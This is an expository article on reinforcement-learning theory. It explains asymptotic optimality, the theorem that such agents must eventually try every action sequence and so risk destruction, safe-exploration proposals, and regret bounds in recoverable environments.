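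None of these agents can be run as a program. No deterministic computable policy can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, because the class contains an environment that calculates the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. The policy gets a reward of 0 at every step, although a reward of 1 is always available. Lattimore and Hutter think this problem is less serious than it looks, because such an environment is about as complex as the policy itself and the world does not generally seem to be designed to defeat a particular agent. They are more concerned about environments that contain another learning agent, since the two might have to become more and more complex to keep up with each other.

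### What a limit says about any finite time

An asymptotically optimal agent may behave badly for longer than anyone will ever observe it. For example, an agent could do nothing for its first billion steps and then follow any asymptotically optimal policy as though it had just been switched on. Under geometric discounting, it would still be asymptotically optimal, because the environment from the billionth step on is itself computable, so the original policy eventually succeeds in it.

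The agents in the proofs can be far slower than this. The first weakly asymptotically optimal agent, which Lattimore and Hutter constructed in 2011, acts on the first environment in a list that fits its history. With probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it begins a burst of about $\log t$ random actions, so it explores for only about a hundred of its first million steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, covering 99 per cent of the discount weight takes a burst of 459 steps, and bursts do not become that long until about step $10^{199}$. If there are two actions, the chance that such a burst follows one particular sequence is less than $10^{-138}$. Inq chooses its expeditions more intelligently, but it follows a given ten-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/1,100 at each step, so the chance of ten such decisions in a row is below $10^{-30}$. These figures concern the worst cases the proofs must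 cover. The agents may learn much faster in ordinary environments, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

Lattimore and Hutter concede that "in practise we usually care about more immediate behaviour". They expect that finding a definition that covers it will be difficult but worthwhile.

One reply is that asymptotic optimality sets no deadline because none is possible for so large a class of environments, as Hutter's example with $N$ actions illustrates. Hutter concluded that no active agent can have loss bounds like those for sequence prediction, and that weaker measures of performance are therefore needed. Leike gives no rates of convergence for Thompson sampling because he considers the usual kind of bound impossible in general environments.

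Deadlines are possible for smaller classes of environments. Sunehag and Hutter bound the number of steps at which the value of their optimistic agents in deterministic environments is more than a given amount below the best. Researchers have proved similar high-probability bounds for finite Markov decision processes. These bounds answer the objection for anyone willing to assume that the world belongs to the smaller class.

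One could also make the standard stricter without setting a deadline. Weak asymptotic optimality requires the number of serious mistakes in the first $n$ steps to grow more slowly than $n$. Lattimore and Hutter mention that one could instead require it to grow more slowly than $\log n$, but they chose the more lenient version because even that is unattainable under some discount functions.

These replies justify using a limit, but they do not make it a useful measure of how good an agent is. Two agents can both pass even if one takes a billion times as long to learn. Failing is more informative, because the resulting loss can begin early. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a Bayes-optimal agent whose test at step 100 has failed never tries action 1 again, so if action 1 starts to yield reward at step 150, the loss begins then. Asymptotic optimality is therefore more useful for identifying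 agents that will never correct a certain kind of mistake than for choosing among those that will.

### The only standard left

In 2015, Leike and Hutter compared the proposed standards for idealized agents. They had just shown that Pareto optimality is trivial and that the Legg-Hutter score depends on the prior. Based on the 2011 theorem, they also listed the strong form of asymptotic optimality as impossible. That left the weak form, which they called "the only possible nontrivial optimality notion".

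But Leike and Hutter doubted in the same paper that weak asymptotic optimality was a good standard. Besides the problem of traps, they objected that it requires too much exploration. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it knows that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They left open what a good standard for generally intelligent agents would be. The weak form is no longer the only standard left, since Inq achieves the strong form. Their doubts still apply, though, because any agent that meets the strong form also meets the weak one, and has to explore at least as thoroughly.

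## Why a guarantee of eventual optimality leads to destruction or incapacity

An agent that must eventually act optimally in every computable environment can never give up on an action for good, because in some of those environments one more attempt would permanently increase its reward. If the attempts are dangerous, the agent keeps taking the risk until it is destroyed or the danger is out of its reach. Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this in a 2020 paper, revised in 2021. The theorem applies to agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, and it makes one assumption about the true environment. For any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses every recognizable chance to bring it about. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost every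 such chance "incapacitated".

### When an event stays within reach

The theorem depends heavily on how it defines a chance. An event is accessible infinitely often if, for some fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a situation that recurs forever and a plan that, followed for $k$ steps from that situation, brings the event about with probability at least $\varepsilon$ every time. The plan must be a computable deterministic policy, and a program must be able to determine from the history whether the agent is in the situation. If no such combination exists, the event becomes inaccessible.

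For example, a robot might be able to recharge at an undamaged socket or a damaged one, where each use of the damaged socket has a 0.001 chance of destroying the robot. The situation is "the battery is low and the damaged socket is in reach", the plan is to plug into that socket, $k$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. As long as the battery keeps running low and nobody removes the damaged socket, the robot's destruction is accessible infinitely often.

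It matters that $\varepsilon$ is fixed. If the socket became safer with use, so that the $n$th use destroyed the robot with probability $1/(n+1)^2$, the robot would have an even chance of surviving infinitely many uses. This probability eventually falls below any fixed positive $\varepsilon$, so destruction by this route counts as inaccessible, even though the first use alone has a 1/4 chance of destroying the robot.

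Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes and receives. Any simple definition invites objections, for example that an agent with a copy running on another machine has not been destroyed. They argue that an exact definition nevertheless exists. A person at a terminal could read the agent's history and answer whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. The wiring of that person's brain fixes a probability of answering yes for every history, and destruction can be defined as the event that this probability exceeds 0.9 at some point. The theorem holds for all events, so it applies under any definition of destruction, and also to events unrelated to the agent's survival, such as the robot injuring a bystander.

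The assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that from some point on the agent's value stays below 1 by a fixed margin. The environment may still give the maximal reward infinitely often. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards that alternate between 1 and 0 have a value that never exceeds 0.503. The assumption only excludes near-maximal rewards for nearly all of the agent's effective horizon.

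### Why the agent has to try everything

The theorem follows from what Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything lemma. If a recognizable situation recurs forever, then for any computable plan and any number of steps $m$, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often.

The proof is by contradiction and is easiest to follow for a one-step plan, such as plugging into the damaged socket. Suppose that the robot, in its true environment $\mu$, uses the socket five times and then never again, although it keeps returning to the socket with a low battery. A second environment, $\nu$, behaves exactly like $\mu$ until the sixth use and from then on always gives a reward of 1, which Cohen and colleagues call going to heaven.

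The imagined environment $\nu$ is in the class of computable environments, because a program for it needs only a program for $\mu$, a test for the situation and a counter. The robot must therefore be asymptotically optimal in $\nu$ as well as in $\mu$.

The robot cannot find out which of the two environments it is in without using the socket a sixth time. Until then, both environments produce every observation and reward with the same probabilities, and the robot's policy depends only on the history. So if the robot has a positive probability of stopping after five uses in $\mu$, it has the same probability of stopping after five uses in $\nu$.

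But stopping is a mistake in $\nu$. Whenever the robot is at the socket with a low battery, one more use would bring the maximal reward forever, so

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = 1 .$$

The robot's own value is lower. If it never makes the sixth attempt, the probability that it still will make one shrinks to zero over time, and so does the amount that the prospect of heaven adds to its value. That leaves its value in $\mu$, which No Heaven keeps below 1 by some margin, say 0.1. The robot therefore falls short of the best attainable value in $\nu$ by about 0.1 or more infinitely often. Its value does not converge to the best value, so the robot is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

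The same argument applies to any number of attempts, not just five. For every $n$ there is an environment in which attempt $n+1$ leads to heaven, so the robot cannot stop after any finite number of attempts.

The same argument extends to plans of any length. Suppose the plan has two steps, such as opening a panel and then touching the wires behind it. The argument above shows that the robot opens the panel infinitely often. The situation in which it has just done so as the plan prescribes is recognizable and also recurs forever, so by the same argument the robot touches the wires infinitely often. Any further steps follow in the same way.

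The true environment in this proof can be an ordinary one, where the socket only charges batteries and occasionally burns out circuits. The robot still has to use the socket forever, because the standard requires it to succeed in other worlds that it could not have distinguished from this one. One of the authors had a similar problem as a child, when he wondered whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

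### From repeated trials to ruin

Suppose now that the agent's destruction is accessible infinitely often. By the lemma, the agent follows the dangerous plan for $k$ steps infinitely often, and one can pick out infinitely many of these trials that do not overlap. Each has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, so the probability of surviving $N$ of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{N},$$

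which goes to zero as $N$ grows. With a 0.001 chance of ruin in each trial, the agent's chance of survival falls below one half after 693 trials, and after 10,000 trials it is about 0.000045. Since there are infinitely many trials, the agent is destroyed with probability 1. The only alternative is that its destruction was not accessible infinitely often in the first place, and this is the theorem.

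An agent can't rely on starting dangerous plans and turning back at the first warning sign if it can recognize the warning and keeps seeing it forever. The lemma also applies to the situation in which the agent has begun the plan and a warning has just appeared, so the agent must sometimes carry on from there.

The lemma also covers the irreversible button, because "the button is still unpressed" would recur forever if the agent never pressed it.

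Recent papers cite the result as established. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, write that asymptotically optimal policies must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, even those that destroy the agent. This summary omits the No Heaven assumption and the possibility that destruction becomes inaccessible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe more broadly that most learning algorithms with low-regret guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours, which is a problem when some errors are permanent.

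### The weaker forms of the standard

Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average shortfall goes to zero, so an agent may miss opportunities if the fraction of steps at which they arise also goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a slightly weaker theorem for it. In their terms, a situation occurs regularly if the fraction of steps at which it occurs does not go to zero in the long run. For any event, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent either brings it about or eventually has no regular chance to do so.

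If the robot comes to the damaged socket on every tenth step, it regularly has a chance to destroy itself, and weak asymptotic optimality dooms it just as surely as strong asymptotic optimality does. If it comes to the socket only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a strongly asymptotically optimal robot still has to plug in infinitely often, but a weakly asymptotically optimal robot with geometric discounting may refuse every time. Even if the next use would have led to heaven, refusing causes a shortfall in value only in the steps shortly before each visit. Because the visits become ever rarer, the average shortfall goes to zero.

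The argument for weak asymptotic optimality also applies to asymptotic optimality in mean, which Leike proved for Thompson sampling, although the two theorems as stated do not cover it. Suppose there were a positive probability that the agent regularly faced a situation in which one more trial would lead to heaven, but never made that trial. The agent would then have a lasting average shortfall with positive probability. Its expected shortfall could not go to zero, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in mean either.

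### A trap counts as success

An agent can lose nearly all the reward available to it and still be asymptotically optimal, because the standard does not count damage already done. Suppose an agent could get a reward of 0.9 at every step forever, but at step 1,000 it falls into a trap where the reward is always 0. By step one million, it has lost about 899,000 units of reward. Yet with $\gamma = 0.99$, its average shortfall over those million steps, the measure that defines weak asymptotic optimality, is about 0.00009 and continues to fall.

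Traps can even make the standard easier to meet. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by entering a part of the environment that it cannot leave and where the optimal policy is simple. The agent then doesn't have to learn how to act well in the complicated world outside the trap, and every action still available to it may be optimal.

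This leniency makes the theorem more striking. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in environments without traps fall into traps when there are any. Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality, a much weaker requirement, is enough to lead an agent to destruction or incapacity. An agent must risk falling into traps to meet this standard, and falling into one does not disqualify it.

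The agent has to keep exploring after it falls into a trap, because a trap with reward 0 is certainly not heaven, and in some computable environment one more attempt would open a way out. If destruction means that the agent's actions no longer have any effect, it continues to "try everything" only formally. It may therefore try some of the required action sequences only when they can no longer do harm.

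### Worlds that the agent cannot exclude

The proof works only if the class includes the imagined environments, some of which look absurd. A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the forum post that presented the paper, objects that people do not explore this way, because general knowledge gives them a fairly good idea of what to expect when they try new foods or meet new people. The commenter argues that the paper's agent must perform well even in universes where the laws of physics suddenly change tomorrow, and that someone who knows they will not change can get optimal results without such exhaustive exploration.

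The post's author, one of Hutter's coauthors, agrees that the true environment has an optimal policy and that one could follow it. But he would say only that we are pretty sure the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. He thinks more realistic kinds of uncertainty force us either to forgo knowledge, and with it some potentially good policies, or to destroy ourselves. In his example, people who slowed some scientific research because a discovery might devastate civilization would be giving up knowledge for safety.

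The commenter is right that an agent escapes the proof if its class leaves out the imagined environments, but leaving out changes in the laws of physics is not enough. A hidden counter in the wall could make the sixth use of the socket special, and so could an onlooker who decides to reward persistence. Similarly, a combination lock stays shut through any number of wrong codes and then opens for the right one. A reward that is neither maximal nor permanent would also be enough. If it were clearly better than what the agent has now and lasted for most of the agent's effective horizon, the agent would fall short of optimal each time it passed the reward up. To avoid the conclusion, the agent would have to rule out every world in which something that has failed many times eventually works.

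Most people would call that unlikely rather than impossible, and Bayes optimality allows an agent to act on this judgement. In one such environment, heaven follows the millionth use of the socket. Describing the number takes 20 to 30 bits, so AIXI's usual weights give this environment between about a millionth and a billionth of the weight of $\mu$, reduced by a further constant factor for the counter and the change in reward. A Bayes-optimal robot can ignore such a small probability when the socket might destroy it, but an asymptotically optimal robot cannot, because asymptotic optimality applies to every environment in the class, however improbable.

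So background knowledge protects an agent only if the agent may stop exploring a possibility because it is very unlikely. The theorem is best read as an objection to requiring success in every environment of a large class, however unlikely, and not as proof that learning about a dangerous world is hopeless.

### Near-perfect reward

The No Heaven assumption is plausible for an agent in a difficult world, but it can fail for one with an easy task. For example, an agent that has mastered the earlier task of calling each step number prime or composite gets a reward of 1 at every step. No environment it imagines can give it more reward, so asymptotic optimality does not require it to try anything else.

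Whether the assumption holds depends partly on how the designer scales the rewards. If the agent considers rewards of up to 1 possible but its designer never gives more than 0.9, there is no heaven, however well the agent performs. There is a heaven if perfect performance earns exactly 1 and the agent achieves it. Cohen and colleagues discuss a designer who decides to give an agent near-maximal rewards forever and builds the agent to recognize this decision. Such an agent could stop exploring, but they consider this basically the same as freezing its policy. That may be acceptable once the policy is good, but it does not help an agent that still has to learn a good policy in a dangerous place.

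They also claim that all existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even when heaven is within reach. They don't prove this separately, but the design of two of the agents, BayesExp and Inq, makes it plausible. Both explore because of the information they expect to gain, not because their reward is low. Such an agent can still have something to learn about an untried socket when it already gets a reward of 1 at every step.

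This claim is about particular agents, though, and does not follow from asymptotic optimality itself. It may be possible to design an asymptotically optimal agent that stops exploring once its rewards have been near-perfect for long enough. The agent would still have to resume exploring if its rewards fell, and the theorem would apply to it in full in a world without heaven.

### Incapacitated, or merely safe

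The second possibility in the theorem is that destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated" and defend the word by distinguishing simple agents from advanced ones. A person or an autopilot that can no longer reach any state of destruction has lost a great deal of normal capacity, though nobody would call a chess program incapacitated for being unable to destroy itself. They add that even a pen gives people the means to destroy themselves, as psychiatric hospitals know.

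Rohin Shah, who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter on AI safety research, drafted a summary of the paper in the forum discussion. He describes the second possibility as one in which it is physically impossible for the agent to be destroyed, even by itself. He considers this rather unlikely, so he expects the agent to be destroyed eventually.

The formal definition also covers some harmless cases. If the robot's owner replaces the damaged socket, destruction by that socket becomes inaccessible and the robot has lost nothing of value. The same is true if the robot moves permanently to a building without hazards, or if maintenance reduces the danger of each use towards zero. An event can also become inaccessible because a rival event came first. A robot that has opened the red door before the blue one can never open the blue door first, but this does not cripple it. Destruction can even be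 inaccessible under the definition while remaining physically possible at moments that no program could pick out from the history. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that, on a narrow definition of destruction, the event could become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that do not amount to real incapacity.

How much these cases matter depends on how broadly one defines the event. A single hazard can easily disappear, but "destroyed by any means whatever" becomes inaccessible only if every recognizable route to destruction closes. Many of an agent's useful abilities are also such routes; a robot that can drive, for example, can drive into a river. On the broad definition, an agent that has become safe in this sense has probably lost much of what made it useful, as the paper suggests, or people are guarding it very closely.

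In the second case, the safety comes from the agent's surroundings. Asymptotic optimality does not require the agent to stay in the guarded area, and if the agent keeps returning to the door, it must try it infinitely often. If each attempt had a fixed chance of success, the agent would eventually get out.

### No date for the destruction

The theorem gives no bound on how long destruction takes, just as the guarantee of eventual optimality sets no deadline for acting well. An agent that does nothing for its first billion steps is safe from its own experiments during that time. Inq tries any given long sequence of actions very rarely, so if only one exact sequence of ten actions led to destruction, Inq could well keep running longer than any machine built to run it would last.

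The danger comes early when a single action can be fatal and the agent still has much to learn from trying it. With the simplified dogmatic prior, for example, Inq almost certainly presses the button within a few dozen steps, even if the punishment is real. In Cohen and colleagues' grid-world experiment, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps.

It is inconsistent to count the guarantee as a merit while dismissing the destruction as too remote to matter, because both are claims about the limit and both depend on the same exploration. If an agent explores slowly enough to be safe for any practical period, it may also fail in that period to find the untried action that would have made the guarantee worth having. If it explores fast enough to find that action, it will also find fatal actions of similar length at about the same time, unless it knows beforehand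 which actions are fatal.

### Exploring only where the model is confident

Shah agrees with the paper that an agent that is never allowed to make a serious mistake needs help from somebody who already knows how to avoid them. But he thinks an agent that has learned a good model of the world can still explore safely in a meaningful sense. It can look for parts of the model where it is uncertain what will happen but confident that the outcome will not do permanent harm, and explore there. For example, Shah often does not know how much he will like a dish, but he is quite sure that it will not kill him. He suggests calling this approach "model-based exploration".

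This is compatible with the theorem, because an agent that explored only in this way would not be asymptotically optimal. It would never test actions that are possibly fatal according to its model, and in some computable environment one of those actions leads to heaven. Shah's proposal gives up the guarantee but keeps most of what people want from exploration. An agent that followed it would resemble the Bayes-optimal agent that read the label before deciding whether to press the button.

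Whether the proposal works depends on where the confidence comes from. A diner can trust a restaurant because other people have eaten there, and because earlier generations learned which plants are poisonous, sometimes by dying from them. An agent without such knowledge has to learn from its own experience, and it cannot safely test which actions are fatal.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a formal version of this difficulty. At each step the agent sees an input and can commit to an action or abstain. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while the reward for committing is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The agent has no mentor, but it begins with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and behaves unpredictably on others. The paper bounds regret for inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, and these bounds get worse the more often the agent meets inputs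 far from anything familiar. If all inputs are far from familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to discover where committing would give a positive reward, and no algorithm can keep its regret growing more slowly than time.

The setting is much simpler than a general environment, and it gives the agent a safe option at every step, which the real world may not. Even so, the results fit Shah's suggestion closely. Caution works in situations close to those the agent already understands, and the further the agent gets from them, the less it can learn without real risk.

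Cohen and colleagues reviewed methods for safe exploration that penalize risk, copy experts, ask for help or restrict the agent to actions it can probably undo. They think researchers first need to decide what they are trying to achieve, because the familiar formal aims are unsuitable. The post's author puts his own attitude more bluntly: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or another trusted party explore for the agent.

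### Why not simply recommend Bayes optimality?

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. A commenter on the forum post therefore asks why they conclude that artificial agents may need a theory of "parenting" instead of recommending Bayes optimality.

The post's author replies that the simplest version of parenting already includes a Bayes-optimal agent, which the parent is there to help. Little can be said in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, because that depends entirely on the prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. He accepts that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but this does not show that the balance is right. If parents can guide the agent towards situations where learning and safety conflict less, one may as well use them.

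In 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen repeat the main point that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads straight for them depends on its prior. In the irreversible button example, an agent that assigns environment A a probability of 0.6 presses the button immediately. If it is really in environment B, it ends up in the trap sooner than many asymptotically optimal agents would, even though Bayes optimality doesn't require it to try everything. The standard therefore doesn't protect an agent that mistakenly believes an action is safe.

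Ebtekar and Cohen also write that in fully general environments no agent can guarantee its safety on its own. This is true, but for a simpler reason than the destruction theorem. As in Hutter's example with two environments, the first action may permanently determine the outcome, and the agent cannot know which action is fatal. Refusing to explore does not guarantee safety either, because inaction may be fatal too.

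The comparison with parents comes from the paper's conclusion. Parents spend years making sure that their children can recover from most of their mistakes. In the paper's words, "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time the protection ends, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Another commenter adds that toddlers left to explore freely would encounter traffic, electrical sockets and poisonous plants, yet with protection they explore enough to become capable adults. Parents can provide this protection because they have survived the dangers themselves or learned about them from others.

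The forum discussion ends with an open problem. If even weak asymptotic optimality demands too much, is there a more modest guarantee that does not turn back into maximizing expected value? One commenter suggests comparing the agent with the best of a limited class of strategies, such as those too simple to encode the single best answer. But the commenter adds that natural classes, such as all strategies that run in a reasonable time, include one that picks the best answer by luck, and that requiring a strategy to do well across a distribution of environments means maximizing expected value again. The post's author has no good general answer and suggests only the paper's own result for an agent that learns to do at least as well as a mentor.

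## When mistakes can be undone, and what regret measures

Asymptotic optimality ignores what an agent has already lost by falling into a trap. Regret counts it, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the first step. After $m$ steps in environment $\mu$, the regret of policy $\pi$ is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right].$$

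The first term is the highest expected total reward that any policy can collect in $\mu$ in $m$ steps, and the second is what $\pi$ collects. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $m$, so the average loss per step goes to zero. Suppose an agent is stuck in a trap with reward 0 when it could have had 0.9 at every step. Its regret then grows by 0.9 per step, which is linear.

Researchers call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in all of them. Machines with $K$ levers are learnable, although Leike and colleagues note that worst-case regret over $m$ steps must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{Km}$. With ten levers, and ignoring constant factors, this bound is about 316 after 10,000 steps and 3,162 after a million, so the average regret per step falls from 0.03 to 0.003. For finite Markov decision processes with $S$ states and $A$ actions,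 the corresponding rate is $\sqrt{DSAm}$. The diameter $D$ is the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another, for the hardest pair of states, and it is infinite if there is a trap.

### Heaven, hell and the button

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy's overview of her research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents, uses a pair of environments like Hutter's to explain why AIXI has no regret bound. The action that leads to reward 1 forever ("heaven") in one environment leads to reward 0 forever ("hell") in the other. If a policy has probability $q$ of taking the action that is right in the first environment, its regret is $(1-q)m$ in the first environment and $qm$ in the second. These add up to $m$, so the policy's regret is $m/2$ or more in at least one environment. Any class that contains both environments, such as the class of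 all computable environments, is therefore unlearnable. Yet every policy is asymptotically optimal in both, since nothing the agent does after the first step matters.

When no policy has low regret in every environment in a class, one can still look for a policy that minimizes worst-case regret, the highest regret it has in any of them. For the irreversible button, suppose an agent waits $k$ steps and then presses. It loses $k/2$ in A, where it should have pressed immediately, and $(m-k)/2$ in B, where it should never have pressed. These losses add up to $m/2$ for every $k$, and so do the expected losses of any policy that chooses $k$ at random, so the larger of the two is always at least $m/4$. An agent can achieve this minimum for all $m$ simultaneously by tossing a fair coin at the start to decide whether to press immediately or never.

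| Standard | If A has probability 0.01 | If A has probability 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes optimality | Wait forever | Press at once |
| Asymptotic optimality | Press eventually | Press eventually |
| Lowest worst-case regret | Press at once with probability 1/2, otherwise never | The same |

Tossing a coin is a poor compromise for an agent that has evidence about the button. If A has probability 0.01, the coin-tossing agent expects 0.255 per step, about half of what it would get by waiting. The policy is also not asymptotically optimal, because in A it waits forever with probability 0.5. It is Bayes-optimal only if $p$ is exactly 0.5.

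Unlike asymptotic optimality, though, worst-case regret depends on how much reward each mistake loses. If waiting gave a reward of 0.9 per step, an agent that waited in A would lose only 0.1 per step, and an agent that pressed in B would lose 0.9. Pressing with probability 0.1 would then minimize worst-case regret, at $0.09m$. An asymptotically optimal agent would still have to press with certainty.

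### When an environment allows recovery

Leike rules out sublinear regret as a general standard because of traps, but he proves that asymptotic optimality implies it in environments that let the agent recover from its mistakes. Environment $\nu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}_{\nu}}_{\nu}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

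The first expectation is the best value available at step $t$ to an agent that has followed the optimal policy $\pi^{*}_{\nu}$ all along. The second is the best value available to an agent that has followed some other policy until step $t$ and then switches to $\pi^{*}_{\nu}$. The difference must vanish even for the policy that makes it largest.

Environment A is recoverable, because an agent that has waited a million steps can press and get reward 1 from then on. B is not recoverable, because an agent that has pressed has a future value of 0, while one that has always waited has 0.5, and this difference never shrinks. With the repeatable button, both environments are recoverable, since earlier presses do not affect later rewards.

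By Leike's theorem, if $\mu$ is recoverable and $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in mean, then $\pi$ has sublinear regret in $\mu$, under assumptions on the discount function that geometric discounting satisfies. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class.

The reasoning is easiest to follow under geometric discounting. Late in its life, an asymptotically optimal agent has an expected value close to the best attainable from its current position. Recoverability makes that best value close to the one available to an agent that has acted optimally from the start. The two agents therefore have nearly the same expected discounted reward from any late step on.

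The sum of an agent's discounted values at steps 1 to $m$ approximates its total reward over those steps. The reward at step $k$ enters the value at step $k$ with weight $1-\gamma$, the value one step earlier with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma$, and so on back to step 1. For large $k$ these weights add up to almost 1, so the sum of the values differs from the total reward by at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$, however large $m$ is. If the values of the two agents converge, the difference between their total rewards, divided by $m$, goes to zero. Recoverability also limits how much better a position any policy can reach, so no third policy can do much better than both.

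Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have linear regret. Suppose the agent must choose at the first step between 0.5 per step forever and a deal that pays 1 per step for 100 steps and nothing afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the deal has a normalized discounted value of 0.634, compared with 0.5 for the alternative, so the optimal policy accepts it. After $m$ steps, for $m$ above 200, the agent's regret is $m/2 - 100$. Its regret grows even though it chose optimally under its own discounting, because regret is calculated from undiscounted rewards.

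### The effect of a fixed horizon

Geometric discounting satisfies the theorem's assumptions on the discount function, but it makes recoverability much stricter than the everyday meaning of the word. Consider an environment with two rooms joined by a corridor that takes ten steps to cross. The good room gives reward 1 per step, the poor room 0.1 and the corridor nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal value is 1 in the good room and $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$ in the poor room. This gap of 0.096 doesn't shrink over time, so the environment is not recoverable, even though the agent can undo any mistake with a short walk. Under geometric discounting, an environment is recoverable only if the agent can recover faster and faster as time passes.

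A growing horizon removes the difficulty. Leike and colleagues mention the discount function $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, under which the horizon grows roughly with the square root of the agent's age. The ten steps in the corridor then take up about 5 per cent of the remaining discount weight at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step 1,000,000. With a growing horizon, a finite environment is recoverable as long as the agent can always get back to any state it could visit infinitely often.

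With the short corridor, the definition's failure is harmless, because an asymptotically optimal agent leaves the good room more and more rarely and so has sublinear regret anyway. But if the corridor is 300 steps long and the agent starts in the poor room, then under $\gamma = 0.99$ walking to the good room has a value of only 0.049, while staying has a value of 0.1. An agent that knows all this stays forever, and its regret is about $0.9m$, even though it is both Bayes-optimal and asymptotically optimal and the environment has no traps. With the growing horizon, the same agent would leave for the good room at around step 4,200.

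### Where the two standards agree

In learnable classes, Bayes-optimal agents also learn, provided they look far enough ahead. This is the content of the self-optimizing theorem, which Hutter published in 2002. The argument is short when one writes it in terms of regret. Let $\tilde{\pi}$ be any policy, and let $\pi^{\xi}_m$ be the Bayes-optimal policy for an agent that lives exactly $m$ steps and counts every reward equally. Then, for any environment $\mu$ in the class,

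$$w(\mu)\,R_m(\pi^{\xi}_m,\mu) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,R_m(\pi^{\xi}_m,\nu) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,R_m(\tilde{\pi},\nu).$$

The first step holds because regret is never negative, and the second because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted reward and therefore the lowest weighted regret. If $\tilde{\pi}$ has sublinear regret in every environment, the right-hand side grows more slowly than $m$, so the Bayes-optimal agent's regret in $\mu$ does too.

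For example, suppose a class contains 100 environments with equal weight and some learning method loses at most 50 units of reward in each. The Bayes-optimal agent then loses at most 50 on average, and at most $50/0.01 = 5{,}000$ in any one environment. Over a million steps, this is at most 0.005 per step. A prior that gives the true environment little weight raises the bound but cannot prevent the agent from learning.

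The inequality compares a series of agents, each planning for a longer life than the last. For a single agent that lives forever, a growing effective horizon replaces the growing lifetime. Hutter showed that a Bayes-optimal agent with such a horizon becomes optimal in the long run in ergodic finite Markov decision processes, where it can always get from any state to any other. That class contains no permanent punishments, so a dogmatic prior cannot be built from it. Orseau's theorem does not apply either, because it requires a class that includes unrepeatable or ever-longer experiments.

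The horizon has to grow because a fixed horizon limits the value of knowledge. With $\gamma = 0.99$, finding an action that yields 0.01 more reward per step is never worth more than one unit of immediate reward, however long the agent uses it.

### A dispute without traps

A machine with 101 levers illustrates what an agent gives up under this ceiling. One lever always pays 0.99. Of the other 100, one always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. The agent considers each of these 100 levers equally likely to be the one that pays 1. The machine is recoverable under any discounting because past pulls don't affect later rewards.

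With $\gamma = 0.99$, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the safe lever, for a value of 0.99, because trying the others in turn until it finds the good one would have a value of only 0.634. The agent therefore loses 0.01 per step forever and is not asymptotically optimal. Thompson sampling that draws a new environment at every step pulls one of the remaining candidate levers each time and rules it out if it pays nothing. It fails 49.5 times on average before it finds the good lever, and after that it loses nothing.

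| Steps taken | Expected regret of the Bayes-optimal agent | Expected regret of Thompson sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 50 |
| 5,000 | 50 | about 50 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | about 50 |

Thompson sampling is ahead only after about 5,000 steps. An owner who needs the machine for only 1,000 pulls should therefore prefer the Bayes-optimal agent, while one who will use it for years should prefer Thompson sampling or give the Bayes-optimal agent a discount factor that reflects the longer use. The Bayes-optimal agent also searches for the good lever once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.9998. So even though no action here is dangerous, the agents differ in how much present reward they give up for a small permanent gain.

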